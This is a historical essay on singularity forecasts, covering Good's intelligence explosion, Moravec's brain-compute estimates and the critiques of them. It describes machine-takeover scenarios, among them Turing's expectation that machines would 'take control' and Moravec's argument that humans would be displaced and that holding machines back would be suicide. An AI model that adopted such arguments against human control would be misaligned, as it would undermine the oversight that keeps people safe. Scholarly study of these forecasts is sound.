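# Singularity predictions from Moravec to Kurzweil: what was forecast, how the forecasts fared and how researchers responded

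## The idea of a machine takeover before Moravec

The technological singularity, or Singularity, is a predicted point after which machines smarter than humans drive change too fast or too strange for people to foresee. Unlike most speculation about the far future, predictions of the Singularity often include dates, and the best-known dates come from three people. In the 1970s, Hans Moravec, a roboticist, began estimating when computers would match the processing power of the human brain. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the word "singularity" its present sense and expected the event between 2005 and 2030. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, has predicted since 2005 that human-level AI will arrive by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045.

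A forecast of this sort has four parts: a date, a capability the machines will have by then, a mechanism that gets them that far or carries them further, and a consequence for human beings. It helps to keep these separate, because a forecaster can be right about one and badly wrong about another. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) looked for what careful accounts of the Singularity have in common and found superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity, which correspond roughly to the capability, the mechanism and the consequence. The accounts differ on nearly everything else, including whether the superintelligence will belong to machines or to technologically enhanced humans. "Takeover" here therefore means any transfer of control over the future from humans to machines, whether by inheritance, merger or conflict.

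Two levels of capability recur in these forecasts. Human-level AI is a machine that can do the intellectual work of a typical person, though forecasters define the threshold differently. Superintelligence is a machine far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field.

Most of the predicted dates rely on a trend in hardware. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate. Moore's law, in its usual form, puts the doubling time at about two years. Forecasters mostly care about speed, which they often measure in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. Suppose a computer runs at 1 MIPS and a task needs 1,000. Ten doublings multiply the speed by 1,024, so if speed doubles every two years, the wait is about twenty years. If the task really needs 1,000,000 MIPS, the forecaster has underestimated it a thousandfold,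 but the date slips by only another twenty years. In general, the wait is the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the speed needed to the speed available. Such forecasts look robust because a huge error in estimating the brain's speed shifts the date only modestly, but they can still fail if machines lack something other than speed.

### Turing and von Neumann

The worry that machines might succeed humans is older than the computer. The English author Samuel Butler read *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived in New Zealand in 1859. In June 1863, as the artificial-life researchers Taylor and Dorin recount, he published a letter in a Christchurch newspaper under the heading "Darwin Among the Machines", which began with the rapid development of machinery. Butler returned to the theme in his novel *Erewhon*, and Alan Turing, the British mathematician who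 laid much of the theoretical groundwork for computing, took it up from the novel.

Turing (1951) presented *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. He reasoned that thinking machines would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to one another. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", much as in Butler's novel. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another warning Turing gave that year. A machine that thinks might think better than people do, and even if people could still switch it off at strategic moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". Turing gave no date beyond "at some stage", and his account of how machines would take control was limited, since they outlast people and learn from each other but do not redesign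 themselves.

The word "singularity" entered the discussion separately, through a memoir of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who worked on early electronic computers and died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, a long memoir for fellow mathematicians, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it was making to human life. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam's one-sentence summary is the only evidence of the remark. It gives no date for the singularity and does not mention thinking machines, and it is uncertain whether the phrase was von Neumann's or Ulam's. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, conceded that von Neumann seemed to be "still thinking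 of normal progress".

The meaning of the metaphor is slightly disputed. Eden traces it to the singularity at the centre of a black hole, from which no information escapes. That reading fits later writers, but Ulam more likely had the mathematical sense in mind. An essential singularity is a point near which a function behaves so wildly that it approaches no limit, not even infinity. On the next page Ulam describes von Neumann's way of forecasting politics as "a sort of analytic continuation", a technique for extending a function beyond the region where it is already known. In this sense, the metaphor describes an extrapolation that breaks down at a certain point. Ulam wrote that most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were amazingly correct. After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, but it did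 not come.

### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied the missing mechanism. An early version appeared in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), several years before the famous one. Good thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from the lizard to a human baby would mostly be a matter of spending many times more, and getting from an ordinary baby to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would develop explosively, by which Good meant far faster than ever before.

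His guess for all this was 1978, at a cost between about $50 million and $5 billion. He estimated the cost from the brain's cortex, which has some ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites. He added that electronic parts would run about a million times faster than neurons, so the figure might be too high. The estimate is rough, and he introduced the guess with "for what it is worth".

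The 1965 paper drops the lizard and argues from a definition. Good's term for the machine was "ultraintelligent", and his argument, with one step he left unstated, goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person could.
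4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it could design one better than itself. (This is the unstated step.)
5. Its successor could do the same, and so on. There would be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would be left far behind.
6. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

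People who quote Good often leave out the proviso. The organism.earth web page *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, for example, ends the sentence just before it, which makes his conditional reassurance sound unconditional.

Good's argument that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one is hard to resist, because he defined it as surpassing any person at every intellectual activity, which includes designing machines. One can object that Good compared his machine with individual people, when it takes large teams to build computers. He had given a partial reply in 1962, when he suggested that machines could link up so tightly that they acted as one, while human committees would still depend on slow speech.

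The case for the explosion itself is weaker, because each machine could improve on the last and the total improvement could still be limited. If the first redesign adds ten units of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total never passes twenty. For an explosion, the gains must hold steady or grow, or each round must be enough faster than the last to make up for their shrinking. Good wrote in both papers that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But in 1962 he had also allowed that machine intelligence might hit a ceiling, leaving people with machines that wrote uninspired poetry and were "merely fantastically useful for information retrieval". He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed, an assumption the argument needs.

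Good's argument concerns only what happens once the machine exists, so it gives no date. He separately judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI forecasts to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, found that Good's dates varied considerably. In 1959 Good guessed twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978, later "within the twentieth century", and in 1970 "c. 1994 ± 10", with a central date sixteen years later than his 1962 guess.

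*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by declaring that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. Good expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He also expected ultraintelligent machines to design later machines, and asked of these, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He was already describing the unforeseeable future that the word "singularity" later came to stand for. By 1970 he was paying more attention to the dangers, and in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) he proposed an association for dealing with them.

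### The founders' promises

Good worked outside the laboratories where people were writing AI programs. The founders of the field also made predictions, which were nearer in time and easier to check. On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a talk, written with Allen Newell, at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. They also predicted that, within the same period, most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

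Simon and Newell supported their predictions with examples of working programs, which Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes at length. With their colleague J. C. Shaw, they had a program that found proofs of theorems. Another program learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. A computer at the University of Illinois composed music, one elsewhere played decent checkers, and a manufacturer used one to design small electric motors. Simon warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few", but said that in a "visible future" machines would handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds.

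IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after Simon's prediction. The following year a philosopher emailed Simon to ask for the reference. In their exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon 1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that he would make them again for the same reasons. "Some people never seem to learn," he added. His position is defensible as a view about the direction of research, but the chess prediction set a date and missed it by thirty years.

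Some other early promises look less extreme in context. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that in the surrounding passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face service. Simon was describing what would be technically possible, and then asking what would be profitable. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, was vaguer about dates but just as hopeful. In 1961, when he was 33, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime" (he died in 2016). In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved".

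In *Life* magazine, Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in "from three to eight years". The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that. This is the most spectacular quotation of the period, but probably the least reliable. Minsky vehemently denied saying it, and Muehlhauser lists other reasons for doubt: Darrach misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot he was writing about, credited it with abilities it did not have, and called Turing "Ronald". The passage should not count as Minsky's forecast, but it shows that a mass-market magazine was printing all four parts of a singularity forecast by 1970.

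Many people were unpersuaded at the time. At a 1961 panel, John Pierce of Bell Labs responded to Minsky's bets on what computers would eventually do by asking, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that even with ten billion circuit elements available, nobody would know how to connect them to simulate a brain. This is a good objection to any forecast that dates machine intelligence by computing power, and Shannon made it before Moore had described his trend.

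Governments then cut some of the funding. A US advisory report found in 1966 that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it, and the government cancelled its funding for translation projects. The Mansfield Amendment required DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to favour mission-oriented work over basic research. In Britain, the government used the Lighthill report of 1973 to justify ending support for AI research at all but two universities. Missed deadlines only loosely explain these cuts. Translation lost its funding because it did not work, and the Mansfield rule was about military relevance. The historian and AI researcher Nils Nilsson even dates a boom from 1975, because the promise of practical applications kept overall funding up.

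Histories of the field, as Muehlhauser reads them, agree that by the early to mid-1970s most researchers had begun to see how hard human-level AI would be and to guard against optimistic predictions. Danny Hillis, later a computer designer, found the MIT laboratory in a state of "explosive growth" when he visited as a freshman in 1974. When he joined as a graduate student a few years later, methods that had worked in simple demonstrations were failing on larger problems. The collection of published forecasts that Muehlhauser used has only three individual forecasts between 1971 and 1992. That count may be too low, because he came across several forecasts missing from the collection and suspected there were many more. The three forecasts all extended the trend in computer power until it reached an estimate of the brain's. The AI scientist David Waltz made one of them and Moravec made the other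 two.

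## Moravec's case for computing power and McCarthy's doubts, 1974 to 1978

Moravec came to this calculation through his work on the Stanford Cart, a camera on a platform with bicycle wheels. As a doctoral student at Stanford University in the mid-1970s, he was trying to get the Cart to find its own way around obstacles. According to 虎嗅网's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview he gave that year, the Cart would stand still for ten to fifteen minutes while a computer processed its pictures, roll forward a metre, and stop again. His adviser, John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", believed that a 1960s mainframe running a million instructions a second would be enough for human-level AI once his research programme was complete. Moravec thought such machines were about a million times too slow, and he told his interviewer that this disagreement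 was his main reason for writing books for the public.

### Octopuses and aeroplanes

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, argued that intelligence might be easier to construct than people assumed because it had evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of vertebrates and molluscs was something like a hydra, with only a primitive nerve net, yet octopuses and squid evolved large brains and image-forming eyes independently of vertebrates. He described a film in which an octopus probes a corked fishbowl, retreats to its lair several times, and finally pulls out the cork and eats the lobster inside. Most birds, he wrote, beat every mammal except the higher primates at certain kinds of learning, using parts of the forebrain that mammals do not have.

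He also proposed how a blind process could have done this. Suppose a device has thirty parts, with two options for each. Trying every combination means testing about a billion designs. Settling ten parts at a time and then joining the three subassemblies means testing about three thousand, plus a little planning. The result will be clumsier than the best possible design but takes far less time to find. Evolution built this way, from amino acids through proteins and cells to organs, and engineers can do the same.

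Moravec then compared AI to powered flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavy things could fly long before people managed it. Flight is "heartbreakingly difficult" without a good ratio of power to weight, but with enough power even a roof shingle will fly, and engineers can refine the aerodynamics by learning from bad aeroplanes. Moravec thought AI researchers were trying to design the perfect aeroplane from first principles, looking for methods that needed little computation with no evidence that such methods existed. Faster machines would let them test rival schemes against each other and would take over some of the programming, so clumsy early systems would help build better ones. This is a milder version of Good's feedback loop, and it starts well before any machine matches a person.

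The history of flight fits the analogy less well. Samuel Langley's last aircraft, in 1903, had an engine about four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but it fell into the Potomac nine days before the Wrights flew. The Wrights had enough power, but they had also worked out how to control their aircraft.

### A million PDP-10s

To estimate how much power AI needed, Moravec compared human vision with the PDP-10, then the standard computer in AI laboratories:

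1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so what the eye sends to the brain is roughly a picture of a million pixels.
2. Near the retina, a thin layer of neurons applies one simple operation, such as detecting edges, to the whole picture. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as such a layer, so it can apply about a thousand operations to each picture.
3. The eye handles about ten pictures a second, which makes 10,000 million-pixel operations a second.
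4. On the PDP-10, a carefully hand-coded operation took at least 10 seconds for a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. A million pixels is about sixteen times as many, so one operation takes 160 seconds.
5. The computer is therefore too slow by a factor of 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million.

Moravec cut the estimate by roughly a factor of ten, because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture, and settled on 100,000 PDP-10s. The thousand is the least well supported number, because biologists had studied only the early layers of a few animals' visual systems in some detail, and Moravec assumed that the cortex does the same sort of work just as intensively. He kept using the retina as his yardstick in his later books.

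As a check, he tried a measure that does not depend on the task. He defined a machine's computing power as (log₂ *N*) / *t*, where *N* is the number of equally likely states it can reach next and *t* is the time it takes to reach one. In a microsecond the PDP-10 could execute any of 2⁵ instructions on any of 2⁴ registers and 2¹⁸ memory locations, which gives 27 million bits a second. Many sequences of instructions lead to the same state, and correcting for that leaves about 8.5 million. For the brain, he took 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not and able to change every thousandth of a second, which gives 40 trillion bits a second. He called the ratio about a million, though his figures give nearly five million.

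This agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because Moravec measured the brain by its switches and the computer by its instructions. He acknowledged that this difference explained much of the gap. If the PDP-10's processor had 100,000 switching devices and engineers could rewire them for each task, by his formula the machine would process a trillion bits a second, only forty times less than the brain. A factor of a million is a fair estimate of the shortfall only for a general-purpose computer running ordinary programs.

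Moravec based his ten-year forecast on falling prices. Since the early 1950s, the price of an electronic function had fallen tenfold every five years, counting improvements in speed and reliability. When a product found a mass market, as transistor radios did in the early 1960s, the price could fall a hundredfold in five years. Moravec expected cheap processors to cause another hundredfold fall, followed by five years at the usual rate, for a thousandfold fall in a decade. About $1,000 already bought a small computer somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, so a million dollars bought a thousand of them. In ten years the same money would buy the equivalent of a million, "putting human equivalence within reach" around 1986.

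At the usual rate, prices take fifteen years to fall a thousandfold, so even Moravec's own long-run trend pointed to 1991. His ten-year forecast required prices to halve every year. An error in the halving time lengthens the whole wait in proportion, unlike an error in the estimated size of the brain. By 1988 Moravec had put the crossing about forty years further off.

Much of Moravec's essay addresses how to make a million small computers work as one. It describes a network, adapted from a design for sorting numbers, that would let any processor send messages to any other at a reasonable cost. It also describes parallel versions of two programming languages, but not a program that would make the finished machine see or reason.

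### What would happen to people

The May essay covered only the hardware. Two months later, Moravec (1976) discussed the consequences in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. Moravec (1977) merged the two essays in *INTELLIGENT MACHINES* and described intelligent machines as the final step in a revolution in the nature of life, in which cultural and technological evolution might completely replace evolution through DNA. He revised the second essay in 1978.

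Moravec predicted that if the hardware arrived in ten years and software kept pace, machines able to think as well as people would begin to appear then, at about the price of a medium-to-large computer. Fifteen years later, early in the twenty-first century, they would cost the same as a pocket calculator. He introduced both predictions with "suppose", and his only reason for expecting software to keep pace was that big computers make programming easier.

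Moravec's argument for a takeover is mostly economic. Machines only as clever as people would be cheaper to make and keep, would not tire, and could work in open space without air or gravity. People could also have the machines improve their own hardware and software, as in Good's argument. Mixed societies of people and machines would settle space first. Those with fewer people would grow faster, and the human share would become "a parasitic drag" and shrink towards zero, even without a war. Good's reassurance had depended on the first ultraintelligent machine being docile, but Moravec thought even benevolent machines would outclass people.

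He did not think this was so bad. Everyone dies anyway, he wrote, and people already put their hopes of immortality in their children and their culture. The machines would probably preserve the information in human minds and genes, and could bring people back if there were ever a reason to. Trying to hold the machines back would almost certainly be suicide in the long term, he argued, because sooner or later a virus, an asteroid or an invasion from the stars would destroy a civilisation that had stopped growing. These dangers are a good reason to want powerful technology but a much weaker reason to accept a future without people, since a civilisation could deflect asteroids without giving way to its machines.

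Moravec offered "the egomaniacs among us" another way out, an early version of mind uploading, which means copying or transferring a person's mind to a computer. The patient lies awake on an operating table while a surgeon, probably a machine, examines a clump of about a hundred neurons and writes a program that simulates it. Fine wires feed the simulation the same signals as the clump. The patient presses a button to switch between the two, and if the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the neurons and moves on to the next clump. By the end, the whole mind is running on the computer, and the patient has never lost a train of thought. The mind can then run a thousand times faster, make copies of itself, or travel to the Moon by radio. Moravec expected people to go on to merge their memories, first with their own copies and then with each other, until individuality gave way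 to a "community mind" that might also include dolphins, whales and perhaps giant squid.

The operation requires far more than fast hardware, because the surgeon has to read the chemistry and wiring of living neurons without damaging them. Moravec gave no date for when this would be possible, and one can't be worked out from the price of transistors.

### McCarthy's comments

The May essay ends with a section called "Bombast". Moravec wrote that early AI researchers had suspected their machines were much too small, but the field had avoided the subject, partly because raising it might cost funding. He also blamed snobbery. Many of the most influential people, he wrote, wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics. Researchers would first find the laws of intelligence, and building the machines would then be trivial. He argued that rocketry would have made little progress with that approach.

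McCarthy (1976) replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, a page of notes in a file dated 29 May. He saw no guarantee that AI's existing ideas could produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times more processing power, a thousand times what Moravec was asking for. He also thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if people programmed them well enough. On this view, AI was short of ideas and might not need new hardware once it had the right ones. But he granted that the shortest path "may well include the million-fold increase".

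In several notes on animals, McCarthy wrote that people probably were the most intelligent animals individually, which Moravec had doubted, and that battles of wits between sperm whales and squid were "far out". He called it a fallacy to argue for neural nets because animals have them, since evolution cannot produce every design that an engineer can, though he allowed that he might have misunderstood the passage. This objection hardly weakens Moravec's case, because he needed animals only to show that some designs work. McCarthy also remarked that most of evolution's two billion years had apparently passed at the lower levels, perhaps on single cells. If so, simple animals evolved into clever ones comparatively quickly, which somewhat supports Moravec.

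McCarthy's comment on vision is much harder to answer. Moravec had written that there were "known brute force solutions to most AI problems" and that slow machines were the only obstacle. McCarthy called this "simply false" and replied using Moravec's own figures. At 160 seconds an operation and a thousand operations a picture, a PDP-10 needs 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, to process one picture completely. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. The newer KL-10 would take about nine hours. So anyone who knew a brute-force solution could show it working on a single picture, even if it ran slowly.

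Moravec left the sentence about brute force in the 1977 and 1978 versions, but he softened some other wording, whether or not McCarthy was the reason. In May, he expected people to build intelligence "in short order"; later he expected it to take about as long as other technological accomplishments. He also added a passage that partly answers the point about the 44 hours. He explained that the Cart's program took several minutes to process each frame and that he often needed tens of frames to tell whether a change had improved it, so a single test took hours. Many ideas that he thought would help would have slowed the program by another factor of ten or a hundred, making each test take days or weeks. A 44-hour demonstration is practical for someone who already knows which thousand operations to apply, but finding those operations takes many failed attempts, which is close to impossible if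 each one lasts 44 hours.

### The dispute after large-scale training

AI systems now get most of their abilities from large-scale training, in which a computer adjusts the connections in an artificial neural network as it processes enormous amounts of data. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known statement of the lesson many researchers drew from the years before such training. Sutton concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that use computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. Researchers had mostly worked as if their computing power were fixed, which made it sensible to build in human knowledge, but far more computing power became available over a period slightly longer than a typical project. His examples include Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov through massive, deep search. This dismayed most computer chess researchers, who had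 tried to use human understanding of the game.

This history vindicates much of "Bombast". In chess, even the claim that McCarthy called false was close to true, because people knew how to search through moves long before they had machines fast enough to do it well. But Sutton credits general *methods* that exploit computing power, and somebody has to invent those. No such method came early for vision, the problem on which McCarthy had asked for a demonstration.

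In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie (2025), an AI researcher who evaluates models, traces what he calls the "Compute Theory of Everything" to Moravec's 1976 essay. He offers evidence from computer vision, Moravec's own field. He spent months at Oxford designing specialised architectures, but in early 2021 a simple system beat his approach because its builders had trained it with far more computing power. *The compute theory of everything* (New Savanna, 2026), a blog post replying to Albanie, objects that computing power is necessary but not sufficient and that large language models are a limited architecture. This is a modern version of McCarthy's doubt about a billionfold increase, but the post does not name a task on which the two sides could test it.

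McCarthy's original doubt is easier to judge, because computers are now about as fast as a billion PDP-10s. Together, those machines would execute about 10¹⁵ instructions a second, and a single high-end AI chip now does roughly that many simple arithmetic operations in the same time. Nobody has achieved human-level vision by running the programs of 1976 on one. Moravec conceded something similar in 2026. 虎嗅网 reports that he had expected advanced AI to consist of modules that people designed for particular abilities, and that he did not take neural networks seriously in the 1980s, even though Geoffrey Hinton was developing them on the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec thought they imitated the outward form of something nobody understood. McCarthy was right that AI needed better ideas, and neural networks, which Moravec had dismissed, were one of the most important.

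Moravec was right that a lack of computing power would hold such ideas back. Neural networks existed in the 1980s but could do little of what they do now until hardware had improved for decades. He also correctly predicted that researchers would make progress by trying rival schemes on faster machines and learning from the results. McCarthy's hope for existing computers looks much worse. By Moravec's count, the PDP-10's main memory held 9.4 million bits, about enough for the text of one long novel. Disks could add to that, and no one has proved that a sufficiently clever program is impossible, but nobody has come close to writing one in fifty years.

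Both men, though, were arguing about the speed needed to *run* an intelligent program. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, a list of interview questions by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2026), includes one about the difference between running and training, suggested by the AI model GPT-5.5 Pro. Developers now often use enormous computing power to train a system so that the finished version needs little to run. McCarthy's 44 hours may well have been enough for a PDP-10 to recognise what was in one picture, if somebody had given it the right operations and enough memory, but finding those operations took training on a scale that no machine of 1976 could approach. The need for training also means that Moravec's target was probably too low. A computer exactly as fast as a brain might learn no faster than a child, and a researcher who had to wait years for the result of each experiment would be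 worse off than Moravec was with the Cart.

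## Moravec's books and their critics, 1988 to 1999

Moravec joined Carnegie Mellon University in 1980 and ran its Mobile Robot Laboratory. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that by the mid-1980s even a supercomputer for AI had seemed unlikely, so he decided to present his thinking "more rigorously and more dispassionately" in a book. Harvard University Press published it as *Mind Children* in 1988. He revised its figures in a 1998 paper and in a second book, *Robot*, which Oxford University Press published in 1999.

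### From the retina to the brain

In 1976 Moravec had guessed at the workload of the visual cortex, which biologists barely understood. He now began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists knew what it did and robot programmers had written software that did something similar. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, set out the calculation:

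1. Each of the million fibres in the optic nerve reports on one small patch of the image, signalling an edge or a movement. One image therefore takes a million detections.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so a whole image takes 100 million.
3. The retina handles about ten images a second, which makes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching it should take about 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion ops.

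The first three steps are fairly solid. They compare what the retina accomplishes with what a program accomplishes, so they don't depend on how neurons work inside. The fourth step assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computation for its size as the retina does, and Moravec changed his mind about how to scale up from the retina. In *Mind Children* he multiplied by only 10,000, which gave 10 trillion ops. He later explained that he had first scaled by the number of neurons and then switched to volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

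The explanation doesn't quite fit his numbers. The 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000, so scaling by neurons would yield one trillion ops. The 1988 figure is halfway between that and the estimate by volume on a logarithmic scale. In "Rise of the Robots", a 1999 *Scientific American* article, Moravec used weight instead. He counted only the 0.02 grams of the retina that process images, found the brain 75,000 times heavier, and rounded the result up to 100 trillion.

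The journal that printed the 1998 paper also printed objections from readers, beginning with Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*. Anders Sandberg, who worked on computer models of the brain, doubted that the retina was typical. It has to be flat, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute far more. He offered a rival estimate. Suppose the cortex has 100 million columns of cells, each connected to about one per cent of the others, which makes 100 trillion links. If each link carries 100 signals a second and each signal costs one instruction, the total is 10 quadrillion ops, a hundred times Moravec's figure. (Sandberg also thought that counting neurons would raise Moravec's estimate, but the counts he gave would lower it.)

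Moravec replied that two small neurons use as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should have maximised computation per unit of volume rather than per neuron. He conceded that the retina might be denser than average, since vision matters so much, or less dense, since it has to be thin and transparent. He rejected counting signals, because "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it".

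The estimates in this exchange run from one trillion to 10 quadrillion ops, a ten-thousandfold range. Covering that range takes just over thirteen doublings, or about thirteen years if computers double in speed every year and nearly twenty-seven if they double every two years. A forecaster can therefore move the predicted date by a generation without disputing any facts about the retina.

### The Deep Blue check

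Moravec used chess as an independent check on his estimate that the human brain was equivalent to 100 million MIPS. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, using chips that IBM had built for the purpose. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed roughly 3 million MIPS to keep up, or about one-thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to a problem as unnatural as chess, and he took the close match between Kasparov and Deep Blue as support for the estimate.

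Only the match suggests the figure of one-thirtieth, though. With the 1988 estimate, Kasparov would have been using a third of his brain's power, and with Sandberg's, about one part in three thousand. Either could be true. The check is evidence against only the lowest estimate, one trillion ops, under which Kasparov would have needed three times his brain's power. Even that conclusion assumes that a person and a machine need similar amounts of computing to play equally well. Later programs running on mobile phones have beaten grandmasters while examining far fewer positions than Deep Blue, so the amount of computing needed depends heavily on the program.

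### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec argued that AI researchers had not had the benefit of vastly faster computers, in answer to sceptics who might point to the field's poor progress as computers improved. In *Power and Presence*, his summary of a chapter of *Robot* (1998), he described researchers moving from $10 million supercomputers in the 1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Because budgets fell as quickly as prices, the power available to a typical program stayed near 1 MIPS, which he equated with an insect. After 1990 that power began doubling every year, and machines soon started to read text and recognise speech. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon vehicle drove from Washington to San Diego, steering itself more than 95 per cent of the way with a 25-MIPS laptop.

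The economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec why, if the speed of a typical researcher's computer sets the pace, one shouldn't fire most researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec worked through an example with 1,000 researchers, each costing $100,000 a year and using a computer that costs the same. The computers start at 100 MIPS and double in power for the money every year, so they reach 100 million MIPS in year 20. Firing half the researchers and spending the savings on computers brings the date forward to year 19. Firing all but ten brings it forward to year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. Hanson pointed out that the example still lacked a rule for how the number of successful experiments depends on people and on machines. Without one, the hardware trend can be used to predict when a sufficient computer will exist, but not when anyone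 will have worked out how to use it.

Hanson also objected to the choice of examples. Progress had followed computer speed in chess, vision, speech and handwriting, but many researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to need fast computers. They had instead chosen problems where programs seemed to lack knowledge, which faster chips might do little to solve. Moravec answered that most human know-how is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. His answer nearly concedes the point, since somebody has to supply the knowledge. The computer scientist Włodzisław Duch made a similar complaint about Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had advertised the number of logical inferences its machines would make each second and had achieved little.

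Moravec expected machine learning to supply much of the robots' knowledge. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (Moravec, 1998), another extract from *Robot*, he described big computers at a factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those in the robots, that would process large sets of training examples and distil the results into programs for the robots to run. Developers now train AI systems in a similar way, but most began doing so two decades after he wrote this. The need for such powerful computers would not have changed his timetable much. If a robot's computer cost $1,000, one a thousand times as powerful would cost about $1 million, which a manufacturer selling many robots could afford.

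### What each date referred to

Moravec's retrospective of 2004 describes how his forecasts changed. The dates in the last column are for the hardware.

| Forecast made | Power needed | Machine and price | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion ops | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | In about ten years |
| End of the 1970s | About 1 trillion ops | A supercomputer, given the effort that went into weapons laboratories | In about twenty years |
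| *Mind Children* (1988) | 10 trillion ops | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| *Robot* (1999) | 100 trillion ops | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Moravec remembered his first forecast as more cautious than it was. In 2004 he wrote that he had imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, but in 1976 he had expected a million dollars to be enough. In the retrospective, the price falls from $10,000 to $1,000 between the two books, but *Mind Children* had already given $1,000 as the price for 2030. The computing power needed rose tenfold between the books, so a dollar had to buy ten times as much computing by the same date. Moravec could keep the date because prices had begun to fall faster in the 1990s, but the later forecast depended on that faster pace continuing.

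Moravec put the power of AI programs in 1998 at about 500 MIPS, nearly eighteen doublings short of 100 million MIPS. If power doubles every year, as it did in the late 1990s, programs reach that level around 2016. With the eighteen-month doubling of the 1980s they reach it around 2024, and with the two-year doubling of earlier decades around 2033. Moravec predicted the 2020s, which left some room for a slowdown. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, thought that Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 2012. Computers might go on doubling in speed after that, but the law could not be the reason for expecting it. Moravec answered such doubts by pointing out that in the mid-1970s experienced engineers had explained in detail why chips could not shrink much further, and manufacturers had then overcome the obstacles with methods already available in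 research laboratories.

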